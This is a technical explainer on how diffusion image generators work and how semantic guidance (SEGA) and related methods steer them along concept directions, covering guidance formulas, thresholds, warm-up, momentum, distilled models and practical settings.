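# Steering image diffusion models along concept directions, and what this shows about the concepts they have learned

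## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what a concept direction is

An image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in a series of small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download and run, use a diffusion model to make a picture that matches the user's prompt. Users can also steer the model with a concept direction, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for a nameable property, such as "glasses". A program adds the vector to the model's calculation while the model works, and the finished picture shows more of that property, or less if the program subtracts the vector.

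Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) first showed, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, that diffusion could produce high-quality images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) outperformed generative adversarial networks (GANs), until then the leading kind of image generator.

### Learning to remove noise

Training starts from real pictures. For each training example, the procedure of Ho and colleagues takes a clean image $x_0$, draws a step number $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and draws a sheet of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise $\epsilon$ with as many entries as the image. It then mixes the two:

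$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. By step 1,000 the clean image has a weight of less than one percent, so $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and outputs a prediction of the noise, called the noise estimate. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added. Ho and colleagues also tried training the network to predict the clean image directly, but early in their experiments this gave worse images.

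A network must learn a good deal about what pictures look like to separate noise from picture. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) states that, up to a scaling factor, the noise estimate approximates the direction in which the log-probability of noisy images falls fastest. Subtracting the estimate therefore moves the current image towards something more probable, and changing the estimate can alter a picture's content as well as its graininess.

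### The sampling loop

To make a new picture, the sampler (the program that runs the steps) begins with pure noise and works backwards from the last step number to the first. At each step the network computes a noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ for the current noisy image. The sampler subtracts a fraction of it, rescales the result, and in the original version adds a small dose of fresh noise $z$, except at the very end:

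$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the noise schedule's value at step $t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise.

Subtracting the whole estimate at once would give a guess at the finished picture, though a rough one early in the run. Ho and colleagues followed this guess through the run and found that large-scale features, such as layout, appear first and details last. The effect of a push therefore depends on when in the run it is applied.

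Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps to make an image. Later samplers skip most of them. *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers*, a guide by the model-sharing company Hugging Face to its own software, recommends 50 steps. Some samplers also add no fresh noise during the process, so the starting noise, the prompt and the settings completely determine the image.

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initializes it. In Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, the prompt is "A watercolor painting of an otter" and the seed is 32. Running it again with the same software and settings should produce the same image. If a researcher studying steering runs the model twice from one seed, once with a push and once without, the push is the only difference between the runs. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the seed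 has to fix that noise too.

### The latent image and the prompt

Working on every pixel at every step takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor, and that most of the bits in a digital image record detail too fine for anyone to notice. They therefore compressed the images first. An encoder network shrinks each image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent image, and a decoder network turns such a grid back into pixels. The diffusion model trains and runs entirely on these small grids, and the decoder runs only once, at the end, to produce the finished image.

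Stable Diffusion grew out of this work. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the encoder of version 1.5 reduces height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. A 512 × 512 pixel image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values, while its latent image has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The network's noise estimate at each step has the same shape as the latent image, with four numbers for each patch of roughly 8 × 8 pixels. Some recent models, the subject of *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), skip the compression and run the same loop on pixels again.

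A separate network, the text encoder, turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a vector. Together these vectors are the text embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions. The models in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) use either T5, an older language model, or a current large language model. In Stable Diffusion, the embedding reaches the denoiser (the network that estimates the noise) through cross-attention. At several layers, the denoiser computes how well each position in the image matches each word vector, then mixes in information from the words at that position, weighted by those matches. The word "otter" can therefore have a strong effect in one corner of the image and a weak effect in another.

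Denoisers come in two main designs. Until about 2023, the mainstream models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, used a U-Net (*oboro*, 2025). A U-Net is a network of convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the grid. It shrinks its input in stages to a coarse summary, then expands it again. The narrowest layer, called the bottleneck, later became a popular place to steer the model.

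The other design is the diffusion transformer, introduced by Peebles and Xie (2022) in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. It cuts the latent image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence through a stack of identical blocks. Their largest model had 28 blocks, each handling vectors of 1,152 numbers, and it beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard test of generating photographs by category. Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial. Most recent large models, including Stable Diffusion 3, are diffusion transformers. Every block has the same width, so there is no bottleneck, and a steering method that depends on one has to be applied elsewhere in the model. A method that works only on the denoiser's output can be adapted more easily. The models in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* output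 a velocity, which is the noise minus the clean latent image, and the noise estimate can be computed from it with simple arithmetic.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that merely takes the prompt as an input tends to follow it loosely. Nearly all text-to-image systems therefore exaggerate the prompt's effect, using the method of Ho and Salimans. During training, the prompt is sometimes missing: in Stable Diffusion 1.5's last round of training this happened 10% of the time. The same network thus learns to make a noise estimate with a prompt and without one. When generating, the sampler asks for both at every step and combines them:

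$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one of the 16,384 entries, the estimate is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, a difference of 0.04. At a scale of 7.5, a usual setting for Stable Diffusion, the sampler multiplies this difference by 7.5 and adds it to the estimate without the prompt, giving 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. If the estimate with the prompt were 0.08 instead, the result would be −0.05, which is negative even though both estimates are positive. Guidance doesn't change an entry if the two estimates are equal.

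A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, and a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. Anything above 1 goes past both estimates to a value that the network itself never put out. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$ that equals $s - 1$, so a scale of 7.5 in most software is 6.5 in their paper.)

Ho and Salimans derive the method from an imaginary classifier that judges how well a noisy image matches the prompt. If both estimates were exact, their difference would point along the change that makes the image most recognisable to this classifier as a match. Real estimates are inexact, and Ho and Salimans warn that their difference then need not correspond to any classifier. The evidence that the method works is experimental. Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. In a toy example with three overlapping clusters of points, Ho and Salimans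 show that each cluster shrinks away from its neighbours as the guidance grows.

The effect of guidance also varies over the run. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) compared guided predictions with the best possible ones on a standard photo dataset and found that classifier-free guidance corrected the most error at high noise levels, in the early steps when the layout forms.

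The subtraction inside the bracket matters most for steering. The network runs twice on the same noisy image, with only the text changed, and subtracting one output from the other gives a vector that represents the text.

### Directions that carry a meaning

The idea that a difference between vectors can represent a meaning is older than diffusion models. Word2vec, a program from the early 2010s, gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus "male", plus "female", lands very close to the vector for "queen". Something similar works in image generators called GANs, which make a picture in a single pass from one input vector. Moving that vector in a certain direction might add a smile. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) point out in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that a direction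 found on one image makes the same change in others. Editing real photographs with a GAN is more difficult, because the input vector that reproduces a given photograph is often hard to find.

If a diffusion model's sampler adds no fresh noise, we can run the denoising loop backwards from a real photograph to find a starting noise that reproduces it almost perfectly. But changing that noise is a poor way to edit the image. Kwon and colleagues report that optimising it towards a described change gives distorted pictures or the wrong edit.

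Rewording the prompt also gives only coarse control, since small changes of wording often lead to an entirely different image, as *SEGA* (2023) observes. *SEGA* introduced semantic guidance, which steers the image by adding a term to the noise estimate. Guiding a portrait of a king away from "male" and towards "female" produces a queen, as in the earlier arithmetic on word vectors.

### Where a direction can go

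A GAN has one obvious vector to change, but a diffusion model runs its denoiser dozens of times per image, and each run passes through many layers. Anyone who wants to steer a diffusion model must therefore first choose where in this process to intervene.

| Place | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | The word vectors, before they reach the denoiser | Usually the whole run |
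| Noise estimate | The denoiser's output | Each step at which the program adds the direction |
| Internal activations | The numbers passing between layers inside the denoiser | Each step at which the program adds the direction |
| Weights | The trained parameters themselves | Every picture, until someone restores the old weights |

The choice affects how much computation a method needs and which edits it can make. An early method that mixed text embeddings needed a separate optimisation for every pair of prompt and concept, and according to *SEGA* it failed on small edits. Changing the weights can take even more computation. DiffusionCLIP, which Kwon and colleagues compared with their own method, retrains the whole network and needs a separate network for each description. Adding to the noise estimate needs no training, but each extra concept requires another call to the denoiser at every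 step. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection-Guided Dynamics Rectification for Text-to-Image Generation*, do the equivalent in models that predict velocity. They describe both the correct picture and the faulty one, and add the difference between the two predictions at each step, restarting from the same noise for every strength they try.

Some of these directions are fixed vectors, which a researcher computes once and reuses. Others, such as the difference between two noise estimates, depend on the current noisy image, so the program recomputes them at every step.

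Papers use the phrase "latent space" for several of these places, which causes confusion. Rombach and colleagues use it for the space of compressed images. Kwon and colleagues call the noisy images of the sampling loop latent variables, but the "semantic latent space" in their title is the U-Net's bottleneck. *SEGA* uses the phrase for the space of noise estimates. Below, "latent" refers only to the compressed image, and every other place goes by its name in the table.

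People push along concept directions for two purposes. One is to change an image, for example to put glasses on a portrait while leaving the face, pose and background alone. The finished picture is the test, and it hardly matters why the push worked. The other purpose is to learn what the model represents. *SEGA* also proposes this use, as a way to see how a model depicts abstract concepts. A researcher might push a street scene towards "carbon emission" and look at what appears. Here the reason for the change matters, because it may have little to do with the concept. The text encoder may have supplied the meaning, or a large push may have driven the denoiser into a range of values that did not occur in training.

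## Steering the noise estimate with semantic guidance

Classifier-free guidance already pushes the noise estimate along one concept direction, the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates. This difference represents the whole prompt, and the guidance scale sets the size of the push. In semantic guidance, the user supplies a main prompt that describes the picture and one or more edit prompts, such as "glasses", that each name a concept to add or remove. For each edit prompt, the method computes another difference of the same kind and discards most of its entries before using it.

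### One step of the calculation

In the form that *SEGA* gives the method, the program does the following at every denoising step:

1. Run the denoiser on the current noisy image three times: with no prompt, with the main prompt and with the edit prompt.
2. Subtract the unprompted estimate from the edit estimate. To remove the concept instead of adding it, flip the sign.
3. Keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
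4. Multiply what remains by a number called the edit scale.
5. Add the result to the ordinary guided estimate and pass the sum to the sampler.

With $d$ for the difference and $\gamma$ for the finished edit term, the formulas are:

$$d = \pm\,(\epsilon_{\text{edit}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

$$\gamma_j = \begin{cases} s_e\, d_j & \text{if } |d_j| \ge q_\lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

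$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) + \gamma$$

The index $j$ runs over the entries of the latent image, $s_e$ is the edit scale, and $q_\lambda$ is the $\lambda$-quantile of the absolute differences. A threshold of $\lambda = 0.95$ keeps the 5% of entries with the largest absolute differences. The guidance scale $s$ does not multiply the edit term, so a user can raise $s$ without strengthening the edit.

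Adding $d$ moves the noise estimate towards the one the edit prompt alone would produce. The sampler subtracts this estimate, which moves the image towards what the edit prompt describes.

The edit prompt contains only the concept, such as "glasses" for a portrait. The denoiser also receives the noisy image, in which a face may already have begun to form, and the image determines where the glasses go. *SEGA* plots the entries that pass the threshold for one such portrait, and they cluster where the glasses later appear. The threshold therefore works as a mask that is recomputed at every step and doesn't have to be drawn by hand. Entries outside the mask keep their ordinary guided values for that step, but they can still change later because the denoiser takes the whole altered image as input at the next step.

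### A ten-entry example

Suppose the latent image had only ten entries, and the differences for "glasses" at some step were

0.002, −0.005, 0.090, 0.001, −0.070, 0.003, −0.004, 0.006, 0.000, 0.002.

A threshold that keeps the top two entries selects the third and fifth. Multiplying by an edit scale of 5 makes them 0.45 and −0.35, and the other eight become zero. If the third entry of the ordinary guided estimate was 0.40, adding the edit raises it to 0.85. To remove glasses instead, the program would flip both signs, and the third entry would fall from 0.40 to −0.05.

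In a real latent image of 16,384 entries, a threshold of 0.95 leaves about 819. The differences there are also spread more evenly than in the example, where the two surviving entries hold 87% of the total absolute change. According to *SEGA*, real differences roughly follow a bell curve. If they followed one exactly, the top 5% of entries would hold only about 15% of the total, so the threshold would discard about 85% of the change that the edit prompt makes. No theory predicts that the edit should survive this, but *SEGA* reports from experiments that 1% to 5% of the entries are enough for most edits, and about 10% for a change of style across the whole picture.

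### Warm-up and momentum

Layout forms early in the run, so an edit that starts at the first step can rearrange the whole picture. To prevent this, the user can set a warm-up, a number of initial steps in which the program leaves out the edit term.

Work on newer models gives another reason to wait before applying an edit. *MAMBO-G* (2025) compared the first-step guidance differences for one prompt across many starting noises and found that they all pointed in the same direction. This is because, in a model that predicts velocity (noise minus clean image), the best prediction from pure noise is that noise minus the average of all images that fit the text. Subtracting the unprompted prediction cancels the noise and leaves a difference between two averages, which depends only on the text. Later in the run, the difference becomes specific to the image. An edit difference is a guidance difference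 with another text, so at the first step "glasses" should give the same generic push for every seed, before any face has formed.

Momentum is an optional addition. It strengthens the push on entries that the edit keeps moving in the same direction. Let $k$ count the steps from the start of the run, and let $m_k$ be the edit term as computed above. The program keeps a running average $\nu$, which starts at zero:

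$$\gamma_k = m_k + s_m\,\nu_k, \qquad \nu_{k+1} = \beta\,\nu_k + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_k$$

The number $s_m$ sets how much of the average to add, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the average changes. Hugging Face's *Semantic Guidance*, the manual for a ready-made version of the method, gives default values of 0.1 for $s_m$ and 0.4 for $\beta$. With these values, an entry whose edit term is 0.45 at every step rises to 0.50. If the edit term keeps changing sign, its contributions to the average largely cancel.

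The average builds up during the warm-up, so an edit that starts late is stronger at first. Momentum also loosens the threshold, because an entry that passed at an earlier step still has a value in the average, and the program adds that value even if the entry fails the threshold now.

### Several concepts at once

For several edit prompts, the program computes an edit term $\gamma^i$ for each, with its own threshold, edit scale and warm-up, and adds them up with weights $g_i$:

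$$\hat\gamma = \sum_i g_i\,\gamma^i$$

A weight is zero until that concept's warm-up is over. The momentum waits until all the warm-ups are over.

Because each guidance term is sparse, several can be applied to the same image without much overlap. A Hugging Face code example adds a smile, glasses, curls and a beard to a woman's face, with thresholds that keep 1%, 2.5%, 7.5% and 4% of the entries, respectively. Ignoring momentum, the four edits together change at most 15% of the latent image at any one step.

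Two edits with opposite signs, one away from "male" and one toward "female", turn a picture of a king into one of a queen with a similar composition. *SEGA* illustrates this with a two-dimensional diagram of the space of noise estimates, in which "royal", "male" and "female" are overlapping regions. The main prompt alone leads to the overlap of "royal" and "male", and the two edits move the endpoint to the overlap of "royal" and "female".

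The arithmetic resembles the word-vector version, but the program applies it to noise estimates at every step, with the word "king" in the main prompt throughout. Wherever an entry survives both thresholds and the two edits have equal scales, the terms combine to

$$(\epsilon_{\text{female}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) - (\epsilon_{\text{male}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}) = \epsilon_{\text{female}} - \epsilon_{\text{male}}$$

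times the edit scale. The unprompted estimate drops out, and so does everything the two words have in common, such as the presence of a person. The pair is therefore a more exact instruction than "female" alone.

### The implicit classifier

To justify the method, *SEGA* adapts the imaginary classifier of Ho and Salimans to edit prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy image $x_t$ shows concept $c$ satisfies

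$$p(c \mid x_t) \propto \frac{p(x_t \mid c)}{p(x_t)}$$

The ratio on the right is large for noisy images that are much more common among pictures of the concept than among pictures in general. It works as a classifier that nobody had to train. An exact noise estimate equals $-\omega_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability, where $\omega_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight of the noise in the image. Taking logarithms and gradients of both sides gives

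$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = -\frac{1}{\omega_t}\left(\epsilon^*_{\text{edit}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{uncond}}\right)$$

where the stars mark exact estimates. Subtracting the edit difference from the image therefore moves it in the direction that raises the classifier's probability fastest.

A small enough push still makes the concept more probable after entries are dropped, because the dot product of the thresholded difference with the full one is the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, which is positive. If the entries follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0.95, the remaining 5% of entries account for about 28% of the sum of squares. A small push along them therefore gives about 28% of the gain from the full difference at the same scale.

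All this holds for exact estimates and small pushes, and in practice neither condition is met. The difference between the network's actual estimates need not be the gradient of any classifier, because a denoiser is an unconstrained network whose outputs need not be the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans add that even a classifier derived from exact estimates might be a poor one, citing earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models generally did worse than classifiers trained directly, even on artificial data that fitted the generative model perfectly. An edit scale of 5 is also not a small push. *SEGA* accordingly states that there are "no guarantees" for the method's performance and relies on experiments to support it.

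Dhariwal and Nichol had guided their diffusion models with the gradient of a separately trained image classifier. Ho and Salimans point out that this resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image so that a classifier assigns it the desired label. High scores might then come from fooling the classifier. One advantage of guiding with the difference of two noise estimates is that there is no separate classifier to fool.

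### Earlier versions of the idea

Adding up differences between noise estimates is older than semantic guidance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, wanted pictures that contain several things at once, which models often mix up when a single prompt lists them all. They give each concept its own text and its own noise estimate. They assume that the concepts are independent given the image, so that the probabilities from the implicit classifiers multiply. In logarithms a product becomes a sum, which leads to

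$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \sum_i w_i\,(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

With one concept, this is classifier-free guidance. With two, it is semantic guidance without the threshold, warm-up and momentum. The main prompt then has weight $s$ and the edit prompt has weight $s_e$.

Liu and colleagues exclude a concept $j$ by using $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j)$, where $i$ is a wanted concept. They always include a wanted concept because a negation alone is ill-defined: "not dark" could mean bright or random noise. In one test, they trained a model on pictures of simple coloured shapes, each labelled with the position of only one object. They then asked for three objects at specified positions and got an accuracy 24.02% higher than the best rival method's. They acknowledge that a denoiser's output may not be a true gradient, but cite experiments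 in which denoisers built to output true gradients performed about the same. If that holds generally, this gap in the theory matters little in practice.

Liu and colleagues' method was meant for composing new scenes, and it uses every entry of every difference, which is a drawback for editing. In *The Stable Artist*, Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) tried to use it to repaint a picture of a castle in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. As they raised the weight, the results became closer to a copy of the painting and lost the castle. This comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it, because it consists of a few pictures chosen by the makers of a competing method.

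The threshold, warm-up and momentum come from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Their purpose was narrower, namely to keep Stable Diffusion from producing offensive or disturbing images. The unwanted concept is a fixed list of twenty terms, among them "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty". With $\epsilon_S$ for the estimate that this list gives, they compute

$$\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} - \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\big)$$

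The weight $\mu$ differs from entry to entry. It is zero unless $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_S$ lies below a fixed threshold. Otherwise it is the absolute size of that difference times a large safety scale, with a cap at 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of this product and 1. The text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.)

If the weight is 1 everywhere, the unprompted estimate cancels inside the bracket, leaving $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_S)$. This is Liu and colleagues' formula for excluding a concept. It is also close to the formula for a negative prompt, a common feature of image software that replaces the unprompted estimate with $\epsilon_S$, giving $\epsilon_S + s(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_S)$. This fits Schramowski and colleagues' observation that their strongest setting often behaved like a negative prompt.

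Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion, generating ten images for each. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the unmodified model's images as inappropriate. The method reduced this share to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at four increasing strengths, while a negative prompt reduced it to 18%. The classifiers also flag close to 9% of harmless images, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate content. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the guidance would make the model generate inappropriate images.

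A month later, Brack and colleagues turned this into a general editing tool and named it semantic guidance. It accepts any number of edit prompts, each of which adds or removes a concept. It still selects which entries to change by comparing the signed difference between the main prompt's estimate and the edit prompt's with a fixed threshold. When removing a concept with a small positive threshold, it changes every entry where the main prompt's estimate is lower than the edit prompt's, or only slightly higher. If the differences are spread evenly around zero, that is more than half the latent image. The share also varies with the step, the image and the main prompt.

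*SEGA* replaced this rule after examining how the values are distributed. It compares the noise estimate for the edit prompt with the unprompted estimate and keeps a fixed percentage of entries, those with the largest absolute differences. The main prompt therefore no longer directly affects which entries are chosen.

| Method | Entries it changes | Strength | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All | One weight per concept | Any number |
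| Schramowski and colleagues | Those where main-prompt estimate minus concept estimate is below a fixed number | Grows with that difference up to a cap, then times the guidance scale | One fixed list, removed |
| Brack and colleagues | Those where main-prompt estimate minus edit estimate is above a fixed number (to add) or below it (to remove) | As above, with weights that sum to 1 | Any number |
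| *SEGA* | A fixed percentage with the largest edit-minus-unprompted differences | Edit scale, separate from the guidance scale | Any number |

In the third version, each new concept weakens the others because the weights must sum to 1. The king-to-queen picture already appears in *The Stable Artist*, which suggests that this example doesn't depend on exactly which entries the program keeps.

### Which models it fits, and what it costs

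Semantic guidance works with any model that uses classifier-free guidance, because it needs only the denoiser's outputs for different texts. Besides Stable Diffusion 1.5, *SEGA* applies it to DeepFloyd-IF, which works directly on pixels, and to Paella, which predicts discrete codes for a compressed image. On DeepFloyd-IF, guidance away from Schramowski and colleagues' list of terms cut the share of flagged images from 38% to 15%.

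The method also carries over to models that predict velocity. *PairEdit* (2025), which edits images with the FLUX model, gives the mixture of image and noise in such models as $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. With $v=\epsilon-x_0$ for the velocity, $\epsilon = x_t+(1-t)v$. Both runs of the denoiser start from the same $x_t$, so it cancels when we subtract:

$$\epsilon_{\text{edit}}-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}} = (1-t)\,(v_{\text{edit}}-v_{\text{uncond}})$$

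At any one step, the velocity difference and the noise difference are proportional, so the percentile threshold selects the same entries from either. A fixed threshold, as in the first version, would select different ones. Adding $s_e$ times the thresholded velocity difference to the velocity has the same effect as adding $s_e$ times the thresholded noise difference to the noise estimate. Only momentum behaves differently, because the factor $1-t$ relating the two differences changes from step to step.

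Each edit adds one run of the denoiser at every step. An ordinary guided image of 50 steps takes 100 runs, one edit raises this to 150, and four edits raise it to 300. (The introduction to *SEGA* refers to "a single forward pass", but its appendix specifies one pass for each concept.) A graphics processor can handle several runs as one batch, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

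There are two ways to reduce the number of extra model runs. The first is to stop the edit early, and Hugging Face provides a setting for this. Xu and colleagues, who correct errors with a related method, found that applying the correction only during the first 75% of the steps kept 97% to 99.5% of the average score. The second is to store the edit terms from one image and add them to another, which needs no extra runs. *SEGA* does this with "glasses", but only between images that share a seed and have a similar composition. In one set of examples, it worked on three images and failed on three others.

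### Models with guidance built in

Running the denoiser twice per step is expensive, and some developers train the second run away. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, a paper from 2022, showed how. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) takes an ordinary model as the teacher and trains a student network to reproduce, in a single run, the combination of the teacher's prompted and unprompted outputs. FLUX.1-dev, a widely used model from the company Black Forest Labs, is a student of this kind. It receives the guidance scale $w$ as an extra input, and *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) describes its output for a prompt $y$ as

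$$v_{\text{flux}}(y,w) \approx v(\varnothing) + w\,\big(v(y)-v(\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no prompt. The model never outputs the two parts separately, so the subtraction at the heart of semantic guidance has nothing to work on.

The formula suggests two ways around this. The first is to set $w=0$, which removes the second term. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* uses the output at that setting as the unprompted estimate. This assumes that the student copies its teacher well, and $w=0$ is outside the stated range, which begins at 1. The second is to use an empty prompt, which should also work because the bracket is then zero at any $w$. In that case, the edit difference is already multiplied by $w$. At a guidance value of 3.5, an edit scale of 5 would act like 17.5, so settings from Stable Diffusion don't transfer.

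Another option is to reverse the distillation. *Flux-dev-de-distill*, a community project, retrained FLUX.1-dev on photographs until ordinary classifier-free guidance worked again. All these options lose the speed gained by distillation. FLUX.1-dev normally needs one run per step, but an edit that also requires an unprompted run needs three.

Models distilled to make an image in very few steps are harder to steer. According to *VSF* (2025), models such as FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo need only one to eight steps and are incompatible with classifier-free guidance. They also leave little room for semantic guidance's warm-up, which defaults to 10 steps in Hugging Face's software, longer than the entire run. *VSF* instead removes unwanted content by flipping the sign of the unwanted words' contribution in the attention layers.

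### Recent variants

The newer methods keep the subtraction but change its inputs or how they set the strength. Xu and colleagues take the model's prediction for a correct description, such as a viaduct with three arches, and subtract its prediction for a faulty one, such as a viaduct with about ten. On a distilled model with the same $w$ in both runs, the unprompted parts cancel and leave $w\,(v(\text{correct})-v(\text{faulty}))$, so no unprompted run is necessary.

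Xu and colleagues then rescale the difference $D$ to the length of the model's own velocity $V$ before adding it:

$$V + \eta\, s(t)\,\frac{\lVert V\rVert}{\lVert D\rVert + \varepsilon}\, D$$

Here $s(t)$ is a schedule over the run and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rescaling removes the stray factor $w$ and makes $\eta$ easy to interpret. When $\eta = 0.1$ and $s(t) = 1$, the correction is at most a tenth as long as the velocity. By contrast, the effect of SEGA's edit scale depends on the size of the difference.

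They tested this on images that still contained errors after conventional optimisation. An AI model scored each image out of 100 against a checklist. With ten extra images per task, scores rose by 3.74 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 4.36 on FLUX.1-dev. Drawing ten new seeds and keeping the best image raised scores by 1.35 and 1.27 points, respectively.

In a further test, steering with the difference between the predictions for the two descriptions raised the score by 4.34 points, while steering with the prediction for the correct description alone raised it by 2.32. Steering in a random direction raised it by 1.31, purely from choosing the best of several attempts. Xu and colleagues chose the tasks partly because their method had already corrected some of the errors, which favours their method. They also didn't test the difference SEGA uses, between the predictions for an edit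 prompt and for no prompt, so the results don't show which of the two differences works better.

Xu and colleagues change every entry and leave the use of SEGA's threshold to future work. They prove that the finished image changes continuously as the strength rises, provided that the correction varies smoothly with the noisy image. Adding SEGA's hard threshold would break this condition, because an entry that crosses it jumps from zero to its full scaled value. Semantic guidance may still change images gradually in practice, but this proof doesn't cover it.

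Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *TPD*, push only when necessary. Their subject is video, and their example is a prompt for a sandcastle that a wave washes away. Video models tend to keep drawing the intact castle to the end. Kang and Zwicker run the denoiser with the full prompt and with the first half alone, and subtract. The result $a$ stands for the missing wave. They then measure how strongly the ordinary guidance update $u$ already points along $a$, and if the dot product falls short of a minimum $c$, they add just enough of $a$ to reach it:

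$$u + \frac{\max(0,\; c - a\cdot u)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

The minimum is close to zero for early frames and rises for later ones, so the castle stays intact until the wave is supposed to arrive. Kang and Zwicker set this schedule by hand. They caution that the wave may not appear even if the update reaches the minimum at every step, because the outcome also depends on the remaining steps and on whether the model can generate the event at all.

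*SemanticSlider3D* (Wang, Niinuma and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures instead of texts to steer TRELLIS, a model that generates 3D objects from images. To make a piano look more futuristic, the method renders views of it and has an image editor produce a more futuristic and a less futuristic version of each. The steering direction is the difference between the velocities that TRELLIS predicts for the two versions, and a slider sets its strength. Five assessors compared the results for 50 object-attribute pairs with those of a method that edits a 2D image and then converts it to 3D, and all five preferred direct steering.

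## Choosing the settings and checking the edit

The settings for semantic guidance are the edit scale, the threshold, the warm-up and, optionally, momentum. *SEGA* recommends values for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but there is no formula for finding the right ones for a particular edit, so users have to experiment. It is easiest to keep the seed fixed, generate the picture once without an edit, and then change one setting at a time.

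### The four settings

The edit scale sets how strong the edit is. *SEGA* recommends 3 or 4 for delicate changes and reports that users can often go to 20 or more without damaging the picture. Hugging Face's default is 5.

The threshold sets how much of the latent image the edit can change. A value of 0.95 or higher suits most local edits, while a change of style needs 0.8 to 0.9. Hugging Face's default of 0.9 keeps twice as many entries as 0.95, so local edits in that software usually need a higher value. *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can only set the threshold by trial and error, which makes edits unstable and can reduce image quality.

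The length of the warm-up determines whether the edit can affect the layout. In a run of 50 steps, a warm-up of 15 or more steps mostly limits the edit to details and style, while a large change of composition needs a warm-up of about 5. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same model, using directions they had trained with a classifier. They started edits to eyebrows 70% to 90% of the way through the run, but had to start turning one animal into another only 10% to 20% of the way through.

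Most edits work without momentum. It is mainly useful for a large change after a long warm-up.

The values in this table come from *SEGA*, which gives no starting value for momentum. The warning signs follow from how the method works.

| Setting | Starting value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit scale | 3–4 for delicate changes, up to 20 or more | The concept is missing or faint | The concept is exaggerated, or features next to it change |
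| Threshold | 0.95 or more for local edits, 0.8–0.9 for style | Unrelated parts of the picture change | The edit covers only part of the area it needs |
| Warm-up (of 50 steps) | About 5 for composition, 15 or more for detail | The layout or pose changes | The concept is missing or faint |
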